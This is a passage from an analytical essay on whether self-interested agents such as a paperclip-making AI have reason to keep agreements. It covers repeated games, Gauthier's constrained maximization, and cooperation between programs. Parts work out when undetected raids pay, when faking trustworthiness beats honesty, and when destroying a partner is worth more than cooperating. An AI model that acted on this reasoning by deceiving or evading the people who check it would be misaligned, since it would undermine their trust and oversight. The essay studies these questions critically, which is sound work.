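Suppose the makers meet every night, face the same payoffs each time, and never know that a given night is the last. Both follow a strategy called grim trigger, in which each leaves the other's wire alone until one of them raids, after which both raid every night. Let *d*, between 0 and 1, be the weight the paperclip maker gives to the next night compared with tonight. A ton of wire tomorrow is then worth *d* tons tonight, a ton the night after is worth *d*² tons, and so on.

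If the paperclip maker always keeps the agreement, its total payoff is 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + …, which equals 3/(1 − *d*). If it raids tonight, it gets 5 now and 1 on every later night, which comes to 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and therefore

*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a weight of 0.5, both courses are worth 6. With a weight of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 30 and raiding is worth 14. With a weight of 0.3, keeping the agreement is worth about 4.3 and raiding about 5.4. No harsher threat could lower the threshold, because the paperclip maker can always get at least 1 a night by raiding. The threat is also credible, because if one maker will raid every night, the other does best to raid too.

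The weight can stand for the agent's preference for earlier payoffs or for the probability of another round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics is almost the same either way. A maker that only wants as many paperclips as possible has no reason to care when they are made, so its weight might be just its probability of meeting the staple maker again. An agent that expects its goal to change may have a further reason to discount later rounds.

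This result holds even if the makers want different things and don't care about each other. Each maker's threshold depends on how its gain from one raid compares with its loss from permanent conflict, both measured by its own goal. Multiplying all the staple maker's payoffs by a million would leave its threshold at 0.5. But each maker must value later rounds enough to meet its own threshold.

### When breaches may go unnoticed

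So far every raid has been certain to bring retaliation. Suppose instead that the staple maker always notices missing wire but identifies the thief only with probability *q*. If it does, cooperation ends for good, and if it doesn't, the makers carry on as before. A raid still gains the paperclip maker 2 tonight. Discovery would cost it 2 on every later night, a loss worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. With a weight of 0.9, this loss is 18, so the threat deters a raid when

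18*q* ≥ 2, or *q* ≥ 1/9, about 0.11.

The same figure applies to a maker that plans to raid every night until caught. A patient agent therefore needs little supervision, provided discovery ends a valuable relationship. The probability of detection would have to be at least one third with a weight of 0.75, and 1 with a weight of 0.5.

An outside penalty, such as punishment by Hobbes's sovereign, can replace the loss of future dealings as a deterrent. In a single meeting with a cooperator, an agent gains 2 by raiding, so the expected penalty has to exceed 2. A fine of 3 is enough if the court convicts more than two thirds of raiders, but if it convicts only a quarter of them, the fine has to exceed 8. The court must also be able to collect the fine, which is easier to assume with people than with an agent stronger than the court.

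These calculations leave out false accusations. If the staple maker wrongly blames its neighbor on one night in a hundred, grim trigger will end cooperation after about a hundred nights on average, even if neither maker ever raids. Cooperation would survive such mistakes under a strategy that forgives breaches, but forgiveness also weakens the penalty for cheating.

### The many outcomes that repetition can sustain

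Grim trigger is only one of the strategies that two patient agents might follow. Repetition makes many outcomes possible, a result called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it long before anyone published a proof. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proves a strong version for two players. If the players are patient enough, they can achieve any combination of average payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than the other could hold it down to. They can do so with a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by departing at any stage, including while it is punishing the other.

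In their proof, both players respond to a breach by holding down each other's payoffs for a set number of rounds, then resume the original arrangement. Rasmusen (1992) points out that other versions of the theorem use different definitions of an outcome or an equilibrium, and different ways of adding up the payoffs of an endless game.

The lowest payoff that either maker can force on the other is 1. The table gives four arrangements they could sustain by threatening to raid forever after any departure. The averages ignore discounting.

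| Arrangement | Paperclip maker's average | Staple maker's average | Weight required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raid every night | 1 | 1 | Any |
| They take turns raiding while the other cooperates | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Both cooperate every night | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Both cooperate one night, and only the paperclip maker raids the next | 4 | 1.5 | About 0.84 |

In the last arrangement, the staple maker accepts losing all its wire every second night, because resisting would leave it with 1 a night instead of an average of 1.5. Nothing in the payoffs favors the paperclip maker, and the same threats could support the reverse arrangement. So even if repetition gives an agent reason to keep the terms in force, those terms may be very unfair.

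The first row is a problem for Hobbes. If the staple maker will raid every night whatever happens, the paperclip maker should raid too, however patient it is. It should also raid if the staple maker will cooperate every night whatever happens, because it will get 5 each time without provoking retaliation. Hobbes assumes that the Foole lives among people who reward good conduct and exclude covenant-breakers. The folk theorem shows that such a society can be stable among self-interested agents, but not that they will form one.

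The political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament. The winner, tit for tat, cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It won again in a second tournament, whose 63 entrants had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates, it forgives, and other programs can easily predict it.

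Forgiveness requires more patience from the opponent. Someone who raids a tit-for-tat player once and then makes peace gains 2 on the first night and loses 3 on the next, so the threat deters this only if the weight is at least two thirds. Tit for tat also copes badly with mistakes. One accidental raid sets off a long series of alternating reprisals, and in the long run two such players average only 2.25 a night, as if they were choosing at random. A more generous version sometimes cooperates after a defection. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that it should do so 25% of the time with these payoffs, but the formula it quotes gives one third.)

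Axelrod's results do not justify recommending tit for tat in general. In a later tournament that closely followed his design, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty. The winner used the opening rounds to identify its opponent's strategy, then played the best reply. Its designer had correctly guessed what kinds of programs others would enter. A strategy's success depends on which others it meets, so the paperclip maker can't learn from a tournament how to treat a neighbor unlike the programs in it.

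### Where repetition gives no reason to cooperate

Suppose both makers know they will meet exactly ten times. On the tenth night neither has anything to lose later, so both raid. On the ninth, each knows the other will raid on the tenth anyway, so holding back gains nothing and both raid again. The same reasoning applies to each earlier night, back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin give this as the classic case in which a fixed ending removes the cooperation that an endless game allows. A known upper limit on the number of meetings may seem to have the same effect. If it did, a shopkeeper and a customer sure of making fewer than a trillion transactions would have no reason to trust each other with the first.

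In practice, people who know when a long game will end usually cooperate until the last few rounds. The argument requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If there is even a small chance that the staple maker plays tit-for-tat, the paperclip maker can do better by cooperating until near the end. Fudenberg and Maskin show that small doubts of this kind, suitably chosen, can support nearly all the outcomes that an endless game allows, including very uncooperative ones. Such doubts are an awkward basis for cooperation between highly capable agents, who would have fewer of them the better they understood each other.

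Breaches that others cannot trace are an older problem. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seize a kingdom. An agent that is rarely identified has the same advantage. If the paperclip maker's weight is 0.9 and the staple maker would identify it after only one raid in twenty, it gains by raiding every night until it is caught. Hobbes warned against relying on other people's mistakes, but his warning has little force when an agent can estimate how often they make them.

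In a large group, the victim of a raid may never meet the raider again. Suppose the paperclip maker meets one of a hundred other makers each night, chosen at random, and only its victims retaliate. On each later night, it has only a 1% chance of meeting the maker it robbed tonight, so the weight needed to deter the raid rises from 0.5 to about 0.99. If everyone learned of the raid and refused to cooperate with the raider, the weight needed would fall back to 0.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar explanation for why people are more courteous in villages than in large cities.

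Spreading news of a raid can go wrong, because a raider can accuse its victim, and makers who believe the accusation will then punish the wrong party. The group therefore needs reliable records, like those credit bureaus keep for lenders. Its members may also need a reason to punish when doing so leaves them worse off. Fudenberg and Maskin extend their theorem to larger groups by adding a condition that makes it possible to reward the players who carry out a punishment.

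Repetition also may not protect a partner that the agent can destroy. Suppose a raid would eliminate the staple maker and leave the paperclip maker with *x* tons on every later night. The threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − *x*). If *x* is 2, the weight must be at least two thirds, and if *x* is 3 or more, no weight below 1 is enough. If the paperclip maker could then collect all six tons a night, destroying its neighbor would be worth 59 at a weight of 0.9, compared with 30 for cooperating, and the gap would widen as the paperclip maker became more patient.

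The Foole had something like this in mind when he spoke of a gain that would free him from the power of other men. Hobbes replied that someone who tries to seize a throne by rebellion cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that success would teach others to do the same to him. Both are good reasons for caution, but they give an agent little reason for restraint if it is confident of winning and would have no rivals left.

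Where none of these problems arises, repetition gives the paperclip maker a good instrumental reason to leave the wire alone, but only while the expected losses from a raid exceed the gain. If it learns on Wednesday that the staple maker will leave for good on Thursday, it should carry out the raid it rejected on Tuesday. A maker that had accepted a cooperative constraint would still leave the wire alone on Wednesday, but the threat of losing later business could not give it a reason to do so, because there would be no later business.

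## Check whether a disposition to keep agreements pays

Suppose again that the staple maker is leaving for good on Thursday, so the paperclip maker could take its wire on Wednesday without losing any later business. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier argued that an agent can have reason to leave the wire alone even then, whatever its final goal. He did not deny that the agent would gain by taking the wire, but he asked whether agents that would take it do better over all their dealings than agents that would not, when others have some idea which kind they are facing.

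A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the highest expected payoff for itself. A constrained maximizer is disposed to keep mutually beneficial agreements with others it expects to keep them. More exactly, it does its part in a joint plan if the plan would give it more than it would get if everyone acted separately, and about as much as a fair bargain would. It must also expect to come out ahead given what the others are likely to do, so it breaks the agreement if it expects them to break it.

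Gauthier distinguished constraint from ordinary prudence, writing that someone who keeps promises to protect a reputation "exhibits no real constraint." In a repeated game, such a person may differ from a constrained maximizer only in the last round, when the constrained maximizer still cooperates if it expects its partner to be constrained too.

They also differ when one party moves first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes a covenant between Claudia and Laura in which Claudia does her part first. Laura then does better by breaking her promise, as Hobbes's Foole would advise. But if Claudia suspects that Laura will break it, she won't do her part either, and both end up worse off than if both had kept their word. If Laura were a constrained maximizer, she would keep her promise even though Claudia could no longer take back her part.

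Laura can't solve the problem by promising more solemnly, because a straightforward maximizer would make the same promise. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Edna Ullmann-Margalit's example of two soldiers who must hold a mountain pass with their mortars. Each would rather run while the other stays, but if both run, the enemy captures both. They need something that commits them to staying, as chaining themselves to their mortars would. Ullmann-Margalit suggested that moral norms play this role, while Gauthier thought that rational agents could commit themselves.

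### When everyone can tell

Gauthier begins with transparent agents, whose dispositions are visible to all. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes him as weighing two arguments about them. Gauthier rejects the argument for straightforward maximization and accepts the one for constraint.

The makers' payoffs show where the arguments differ. Suppose that half of the agents the paperclip maker meets will cooperate with it and half will raid, whatever the maker's own disposition. As a straightforward maximizer, it gets 5 from the first half and 1 from the second, an average of 3. As a constrained maximizer, it gets 3 and 1, an average of 2, so it does better as a straightforward maximizer.

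Now suppose instead that half of the others are constrained maximizers, who cooperate only with their own kind. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 from everybody, while a constrained one gets 3 from half of them and 1 from the rest, for an average of 2. The constrained maximizer does better because the others' behavior now depends on the disposition they see. If dispositions are visible and others respond to them, only this second calculation is correct.

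### When others can partly tell

Most agents are harder to read. Gauthier calls people translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty. He works out how accurate these judgments must be for a disposition to keep agreements to pay.

Scale the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator gives 1 and being exploited gives 0. Mutual defection gives *u* and mutual cooperation gives *v*. Dividing the makers' payoffs by five gives *u* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.6. Three probabilities matter:

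- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers among the agents one may meet;
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognize each other and so cooperate;
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximizer misjudges a straightforward one, which then exploits it.

In every other case both sides defect and get *u*. A constrained maximizer does better than this when it meets another and they recognize each other, which has probability *rp* and brings an extra *v* − *u*. It does worse when a straightforward maximizer exploits it, which has probability (1 − *r*)*q* and costs it *u*. Its expected payoff is therefore

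*u* + *rp*(*v* − *u*) − (1 − *r*)*qu*.

A straightforward maximizer does better than *u* only when it exploits a constrained one. This has probability *rq* and brings an extra 1 − *u*, so its expected payoff is

*u* + *rq*(1 − *u*).

Constraint pays if the first total is larger than the second:

*rp*(*v* − *u*) > *rq*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*qu*.

Dividing both sides by *rq*(*v* − *u*) gives Gauthier's condition:

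*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*)/(*v* − *u*) + (1 − *r*)*u*/(*r*(*v* − *u*)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the damage straightforward maximizers do, and it grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. With the makers' payoffs, the right-hand side is 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

The ratio *p*/*q* is hard to picture, so the last column of the table converts it into how accurately constrained maximizers judge their partners. The conversion holds if a constrained maximizer is equally likely to judge any partner correctly, and if two constrained maximizers cooperate only when each has judged the other correctly.

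| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 74% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 77% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 88% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 98% |

Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a ratio of 4. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximizer averages 1.7 tons of wire and a straightforward one 1.4. If only a tenth is constrained, the constrained maximizer averages 0.98 tons and the straightforward one 1.08. The constrained maximizer would then do better to trust nobody and get one ton every time.

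Since *v* is less than 1, the ratio must always exceed 1. Agents that judge partners at random cannot meet this condition, because they recognize each other no more often than they fall victim to a cheat. An agent whose disposition nobody can detect therefore has no reason, on Gauthier's argument, to accept a constraint.

### Where the other constrained maximizers come from

The calculation takes *r* as given, but *r* depends on other agents' decisions if they are also choosing their dispositions. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that Gauthier's argument works only for a single agent that enters a population of simple rule-followers. He finds that when two rational agents meet and each chooses a disposition, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

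The two makers show part of the difficulty. Suppose each chooses its disposition once, before a single meeting, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2 as before. Their expected payoffs in tons, with the paperclip maker's first, are these:

| | Staple maker constrained | Staple maker straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maker constrained** | 2.6, 2.6 | 0.8, 1.8 |
| **Paperclip maker straightforward** | 1.8, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

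This is now an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each maker does best to match the other, so each has reason to be constrained if it expects the other to be, and straightforward if it doesn't. The paperclip maker should choose constraint if it thinks there is more than a one in five chance that the staple maker will. That threshold may seem low, but nothing in the table gives the paperclip maker reason to think it is met, and the staple maker is in the same position.

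Gauthier came to a similar view of his problem. *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky 2006) reports that from 1993 on he stopped defending the details of his book. He decided that the prisoner's dilemma had been the wrong place to start, and that a theory of rational cooperation had to solve an assurance game, in which plans and trust matter as well as payoffs. This is a considerable retreat from his original argument, which was meant to give any rational agent a reason to be trustworthy that it could find by reflection alone. In an assurance game, an agent also needs grounds for thinking that others have reached the same conclusion.

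### Pretending to be constrained

In Gauthier's model, an agent benefits when others take it for a constrained maximizer, whether or not it is one, so it might do better still by faking constraint. If half the population is constrained, and *p* and *q* are as before, an honest constrained maximizer averages 1.7 tons. A straightforward maximizer that fools constrained ones with probability *s* averages 1 + 2*s* tons, so it does better than the honest agent once *s* exceeds 0.35. If it could fool them all, it would average 3 tons, while an honest constrained maximizer would average only 2 even with perfect recognition.

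Gauthier's argument that constraint pays relies on humans being bad enough at faking a cooperative disposition. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies that whether constraint pays depends on who is dealing with whom. An agent might have reason to keep its agreements with a shrewd partner but cheat a naive one, and the better it was at hiding its intentions, the fewer agreements it would have reason to keep. It would also have reason to make its partners worse judges of character, as long as they didn't notice.

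Celeste Friend objects that people often become easier to read as they come to trust each other, so being readable may be a result of cooperation, in which case it can't explain how cooperation begins. She adds that people who could see all of one another's motives would also see the self-interest behind the good behavior, which might put them off. The staple maker wouldn't be put off, because it only needs to know that its wire is safe.

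These objections limit Gauthier's claim without refuting it, because his condition already includes *q*. They restrict it to populations in which agents are unlikely to pass for something they are not. The chance of this could be much lower among artificial agents that can inspect each other's code than among people.

### Exploiting those who always cooperate

Gauthier compares constraint with only one alternative. In *Artificial Morality*, Peter Danielson tests a wider range by writing simple programs to play games like the prisoner's dilemma. His "moral robots" do better than their amoral competitors in a tournament. He agrees with Gauthier that a rational agent can accept moral constraints, but finds that another kind of cooperator can do better than Gauthier's.

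A reciprocal cooperator cooperates only with partners whose cooperation depends on getting cooperation in return. It leaves a constrained maximizer's wire alone, because it would lose that partner's cooperation if it raided. It raids unconditional cooperators, because they never raid anybody and so will cooperate with it anyway.

Suppose every agent can see every other's disposition, one agent in ten is an unconditional cooperator, and all the rest are constrained or reciprocal. A constrained maximizer cooperates with everyone and averages 3 tons. A reciprocal cooperator gets 3 from nine out of ten partners and 5 from the tenth, an average of 3.2. A straightforward maximizer gets 5 from the unconditional cooperators and 1 from everybody else, an average of 1.4. The reciprocal cooperator keeps nearly all the benefits of being trustworthy and gains a little more by defecting against those who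 would have trusted it regardless.

This shows an oddity in Gauthier's definition, which Carlsmith also noticed. A constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, including a partner that would cooperate no matter what. But Gauthier recommends constraint because others won't cooperate with agents that lack it. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate anyway, so by Gauthier's own reasoning a rational agent should exploit it.

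The advantage disappears if no unconditional cooperators remain, because reciprocal and constrained agents then treat each other identically. They may still differ in other respects, such as how they treat agents that tolerate exploiters. Danielson (2002) notes in *Competition among cooperators* that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies can survive evolutionary pressure, and considers a conjecture that fewer would survive in competition with one another. An agent persuaded that some constraint would benefit it would still have to find out which one benefits it most among the agents it meets. If Danielson's early result is a guide, that constraint would not protect the most trusting of those agents.

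### From having the disposition to acting on it

Suppose becoming a constrained maximizer does benefit an agent. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* divides the conclusion Gauthier then draws into two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition, because it gives an agent the highest utility it can in practice attain with others who have it. The second is that it is rational to act on the disposition once an agent has acquired it.

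The second step is more disputed. By Wednesday, the paperclip maker has already received any benefits of seeming trustworthy. It can now take five tons of wire or stop at three, and it wants more wire. One can agree that the paperclip maker was right to become an agent that would stop at three and still think that stopping is a mistake.

Derek Parfit gave the best-known case of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens a safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a while, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. The man was right to take the drug, but having a good reason to take it doesn't make what he does under its influence rational. On this view, Gauthier has shown at most that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally.

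In Carlsmith's less grim case, Eccentric Ed offers you ten million dollars to press a button that will dispose you, for the next four hours, to tear out a handful of your hair whenever someone shouts "Eureka!" with enough enthusiasm. You press it, take the money and go home, where your roommate excitedly shouts the word. Pressing the button was obviously rational, but Carlsmith is inclined to say that tearing out your hair is not.

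He then supposes instead that you foolishly turned Ed down and are at home without the money when your roommate shouts. If an act is rational whenever it *would have been* rational to dispose yourself to do it, you should still tear out your hair. You should do so even if you have never met Ed, since he could have made you an offer. So a defender of Gauthier needs a principle that applies to the paperclip maker on Wednesday but not to someone who has never met Ed.

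The dispute over the word "rational" may matter in practice, depending on how an agent acquires its disposition to keep agreements, which Gauthier did not explain. If the paperclip maker has altered itself so thoroughly that it will leave the wire alone, the staple maker can rely on it whatever philosophers call its behavior. Carlsmith says that he doesn't much mind about the label. But an agent might instead try to become constrained simply by concluding that constraint is rational. If that conclusion is false, a good reasoner may discover the error on Wednesday, and a partner that foresees this will not trust it on Monday.

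### Whether the idea contradicts game theory

Some game theorists think the basic logic of their subject settles this question, and have charged Gauthier with contradicting it. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* cites the economist Ken Binmore as an example. The charge depends on what the numbers in a payoff table mean. Some theorists treat them as a record of what the players would choose, perhaps even in that very game. If a higher number for defecting just means that the player would defect, then a rational player can't cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. If a player did cooperate, the table must have had the wrong numbers in it.

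Sugden avoids this by taking the payoffs from the choices a player would make if no other rational agent were involved. If a paperclip maker would pick five tons of wire over three in that situation, it has a higher payoff for five tons. This leaves open how it should choose when another agent is choosing too, so Gauthier can propose an answer. This seems right, and it suits agents with a definite goal especially well, because the number of paperclips a ton of wire will make does not depend on how anyone plays. But Sugden has shown only that Gauthier's claim is coherent, not that it is true.

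Sugden thinks the claim makes better sense as a kind of team reasoning, which he explains with an example from football. One player is about to pass to a teammate, and each must move left or right without communicating. They have an 11% chance of scoring if both go right, a 10% chance if both go left, and no chance if they go different ways. A player who asks "What should I do, given what I expect of my teammate?" gets no definite answer, because right is better only if the teammate also goes right, and the teammate is asking the same question. If each asks "What should *we* do?" instead, the answer is clearly that both should go right.

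On this reading, a constrained maximizer asks which joint plan would be good for both parties, then does its part if it expects the other to do the same. Team reasoning describes how a constrained maximizer thinks and is useful even to selfish players, but that doesn't show that the paperclip maker should keep thinking that way. Neither footballer could gain by letting the other down, because both want the same goal scored. The makers want different things, and on Wednesday one of them could gain two tons by abandoning team reasoning.

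### Resolute choice and the choice of policies

Edward McClennen offered a more direct answer. An agent that decides afresh at every moment can only adopt plans that it will still want to carry out when the time comes. A resolute agent chooses the best plan available and carries it out, even if it would choose differently when considering only the present moment. If both agents care only about wire and the staple maker can tell which kind it is dealing with, the resolute agent gets three tons of wire and the other gets one. According to Uzan-Milofsky, Gauthier took up McClennen's idea in the 1990s and came to speak of deliberation instead of maximizing.

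Being better off with a plan than without one can't be sufficient to justify carrying it out. A resolute paperclip maker could add that it has nothing to regret, since it ends up with three tons after keeping the agreement and would have had one if it had never made it. But someone who tears out their hair after taking Ed's ten million dollars also ends up far better off than if they had turned him down.

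Uzan-Milofsky is not persuaded. She thinks an agent will naturally follow its own interest when that conflicts with mutual advantage, even if it has calculated that constraint is better overall. She also suspects Gauthier of assuming what he set out to prove. If "full rationality" already means pursuing mutual advantage, it contains the impartiality he hoped to derive from it. This second objection would be serious for a theory of morality, but it is less damaging here because the paperclip maker doesn't need to be impartial as long as it leaves the wire where it is.

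McClennen's conclusion follows from some decision theories in which an agent evaluates whole policies, meaning rules for what to do in each possible situation. According to updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy that had the best expected results before the agent learned which situation it was in. In functional decision theory, a close relative, the agent considers what would follow if its way of deciding produced a certain output, including the effects on anyone who had predicted that output.

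These theories have an advantage over the bare appeal to dispositions because they treat Ed's offer and the agreement differently. In the case known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the driver can see that the man will pay on arrival. A man who decides act by act won't pay once he is safe in town, so the driver leaves him in the desert. A policy of paying would save his life. Ed pays you to press a button and doesn't care what happens afterwards, so the best policy is to press it and then keep your hair if the button leaves you any choice. The staple maker is like the driver if it cooperates only when it can tell that the paperclip maker will too.

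It can therefore be rational for an agent like this to keep an agreement on Wednesday, even if not every useful disposition makes the acts it produces rational. But a policy is best only from some point of view. On Monday, before the agreement, a policy of keeping it looks best because the staple maker will respond to that policy. By Wednesday, the staple maker has already held back and can no longer respond, so a raid looks best. Thought experiments usually specify the earlier point of view. An agent in the middle of its life already knows a great deal, as Carlsmith points out, and there is no rule for how much of this knowledge it should set aside when it chooses a policy.

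### Agreements that nobody made

So far the two makers have had an actual agreement. Gauthier's constrained maximizers also abide by terms that they *would* have accepted in a fair bargain, even if none took place. Otherwise his theory could not produce a general morality, because most people have never negotiated with most others.

This requires an account of what a rational bargain would be. Suppose each maker can spend the day either gathering a ton of wire for itself or helping the other. The staple maker's help brings the paperclip maker three tons, and the paperclip maker's help brings the staple maker two. With no agreement, each gathers one ton a day. If both always help, the paperclip maker gets three tons a day and the staple maker gets two. But the staple maker may object that it gains only one ton from this, while the paperclip maker gains two.

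Under Gauthier's rule, each agent should give up the same fraction, as small as possible, of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than with no agreement. That maximum gain is 2.5 tons a day for the paperclip maker and about 1.67 for the staple maker. The fraction here is one third, so the staple maker takes every ninth day off from helping. The paperclip maker then averages about 2.67 tons a day and the staple maker about 2.11. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximizing the product of the two gains instead, and by his rule both should help every day.

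Each rule has respectable arguments for it, and each maker has an obvious reason to prefer one of them. Two agents could both be willing to honor a fair bargain and still disagree about which bargain is fair. They might also disagree about the Lockean proviso, Gauthier's restriction on the positions from which bargainers may start.

Even if everyone agreed on the terms, the paperclip maker would still need a reason to keep an agreement it never made. Carlsmith recalls an acquaintance who said he favored keeping the contracts he would have signed. But there are circumstances in which anyone would have signed a contract with Eccentric Ed, so this rule depends on which circumstances count. Gauthier answered in 2013 that society can't actually hold such a bargaining session, but that following the principles we would have agreed on brings it as close as possible to a voluntary association. That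 may appeal to people who value voluntary association, but the paperclip maker doesn't, and we can't assume that it does in an argument meant for agents with any goal.

Carlsmith offers a more modest defense. Agents that can recognize each other as willing to follow reasonable terms can avoid haggling and fighting, and go straight to a result that suits both. This gives the paperclip maker an instrumental reason to cooperate, but on whatever terms the others already expect. If everyone in the district follows Nash's rule, the paperclip maker has reason to follow it too, regardless of Gauthier's arguments for his own rule.

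### Adding assumptions about what agents want

Michael Moehler, who also derives morality from self-interest, holds in *Contractarianism* that contractarian morality is a means to an end, but that instrumental rationality alone cannot produce it. He thinks critics have been attacking the claim that it can, which nobody in his tradition should make. Rational choice theory supports several bargaining rules and provides no way to choose among them. A moral theory has to add a "context of choice," meaning assumptions about the agents' circumstances and some of their interests. He considers this legitimate as long as none of the added assumptions is itself moral.

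Moehler adds a kind of agent he calls *homo prudens*, modeled on Hobbes. It looks ahead and values its life and the gains of lasting peace above anything it could win in a particular conflict. It is roughly equal to the others and can't foresee its position in future conflicts, so it expects to be the stronger party in some and the weaker in others. Moehler asks which principle such agents would choose for settling disputes when every other peaceful method has failed.

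Moehler argues that they would accept two conditions. Each must first receive the minimum it needs to survive, if there is enough for everyone, because an agent facing ruin has no reason to keep the peace. Each must then be free to use its actual bargaining power over the rest, since agents will do so anyway. Suppose that the makers are disputing three tons, that each needs one ton to stay in business, and that the stronger can win three quarters of whatever they bargain over. If they bargained over all three tons, the weaker would get 0.75 tons and would have to close. Under Moehler's principle, each takes one ton first and they bargain over the third, so the stronger gets 1.75 tons and the weaker gets 1.25.

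Moehler claims another advantage over Gauthier, which is that Moehler's agents need no special power to commit themselves. They value peace most, and a breach endangers it, so cheating is irrational by ordinary standards. But this means that they have an incentive to keep the principle and have not accepted a constraint. Because Moehler has given them an overriding interest in peace, a breach would never serve their goals better.

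The paperclip maker values peace only for the paperclips it makes possible. Moehler's reasoning applies to it if it needs lasting peace as much as *homo prudens* does, but not if it could secure more wire by a single decisive attack. In that case, being more instrumentally rational would not give it an interest in lasting peace. J. P. Messina and David Wiens doubt that morality follows from "nothing but the standard conception of instrumental rationality," and Moehler agrees that it doesn't. He regards this as a clarification of the contractarian project, but for agents with arbitrary goals it is closer to a concession, because the assumptions he adds about what agents want may not hold for them.

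### The wrong kind of reason

Carlsmith doubts that we would have what we wanted from morality even if all these problems could be fixed and every agent had instrumental reason to become a constrained maximizer. He imagines an egoist who comes across a homeless man asleep in an alley, beats him up for fun and gets away with it. According to Gauthier, the egoist has made a complicated mistake about his own interests, the same sort of error as failing to save enough for retirement. The homeless man would have insisted on a rule against such beatings, the egoist would have gained from the agreement containing that rule, and others would have excluded the egoist from it had they known what he was like. On this account, the homeless man's suffering matters only because it helps explain why the egoist loses out.

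Gauthier's reasons would also extend to things that can't suffer. Carlsmith describes a machine with no consciousness that is useful to cooperate with and "prefers" that nobody take gummy bears into a certain patch of desert. The egoist would have the same kind of reason to keep gummy bears out of that patch as he has not to beat up the homeless man.

An agent that is moral for these reasons will be moral reluctantly. It accepts constraints only to gain cooperation, and it will accept as little constraint as it can. It has no objection to deceiving its partners about how far it can be trusted, or to confusing them so that they stop checking, whenever being disposed to do so would not have lost it their cooperation. Gauthier thought that people who take part in fair and rewarding arrangements come to care about the others involved, as members of an orchestra might. Many people do, but this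 is a fact about human psychology, and nothing in the theory suggests that the paperclip maker would come to care about the staple maker.

Carlsmith once thought the objection was nearly decisive but now finds it less convincing. If reasons depend on what an agent cares about, and an agent cares only about paperclips, then any reason it has to treat someone decently must ultimately concern paperclips. Gauthier at least tried to find such a reason. He didn't need an argument for people who care about the homeless man, since they can still refrain from hurting him out of concern for him.

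## Check what agents can verify about each other's programs and goals

Gauthier's condition depends on how well agents can tell who keeps agreements and who only pretends to. People have to judge this from manner and past conduct. The two makers are software, so each could in principle read the other's program before deciding what to do about the wire.

### A program that cooperates with its copy

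Suppose each maker submits a program instead of choosing a move directly. A computer gives each program the text of the other and runs them both, and each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect". The makers still meet only once, and the payoffs are unchanged.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, analyzed this game using John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. He considered a program that compares the other program's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. If both makers submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If the paperclip maker submits anything else, the staple maker's program finds a difference and defects, so the paperclip maker gets at most 1. Neither maker can gain by switching programs, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium.

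This program follows a cooperative constraint. It leaves the wire alone even though its copy will cooperate and a raid would therefore bring 5. It also avoids the difficulty about Wednesday, because the paperclip maker makes its decision when it writes the program, and the staple maker's move depends on that program.

But an extra space in the text is enough to prevent cooperation. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines two programmers with the same idea. One writes a program that cooperates if the texts are equal and otherwise defects. The other writes a program that defects if the texts differ and otherwise cooperates. Because their texts differ, the programs defect against each other. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) makes the same point about an added comment, which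 has no effect on what a program does. The programmers would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. They could instead give their programs a list of acceptable partners, but this helps only with partners that somebody thought to list.

### Proving that the other will cooperate

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) proposed FairBot, a program that responds to what the other program will do rather than how it is written. FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that will defect against it.

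When two FairBots meet, they both cooperate. Each does so only if it can prove that the other will. Although this condition is circular, both proof searches succeed because of a theorem in logic.

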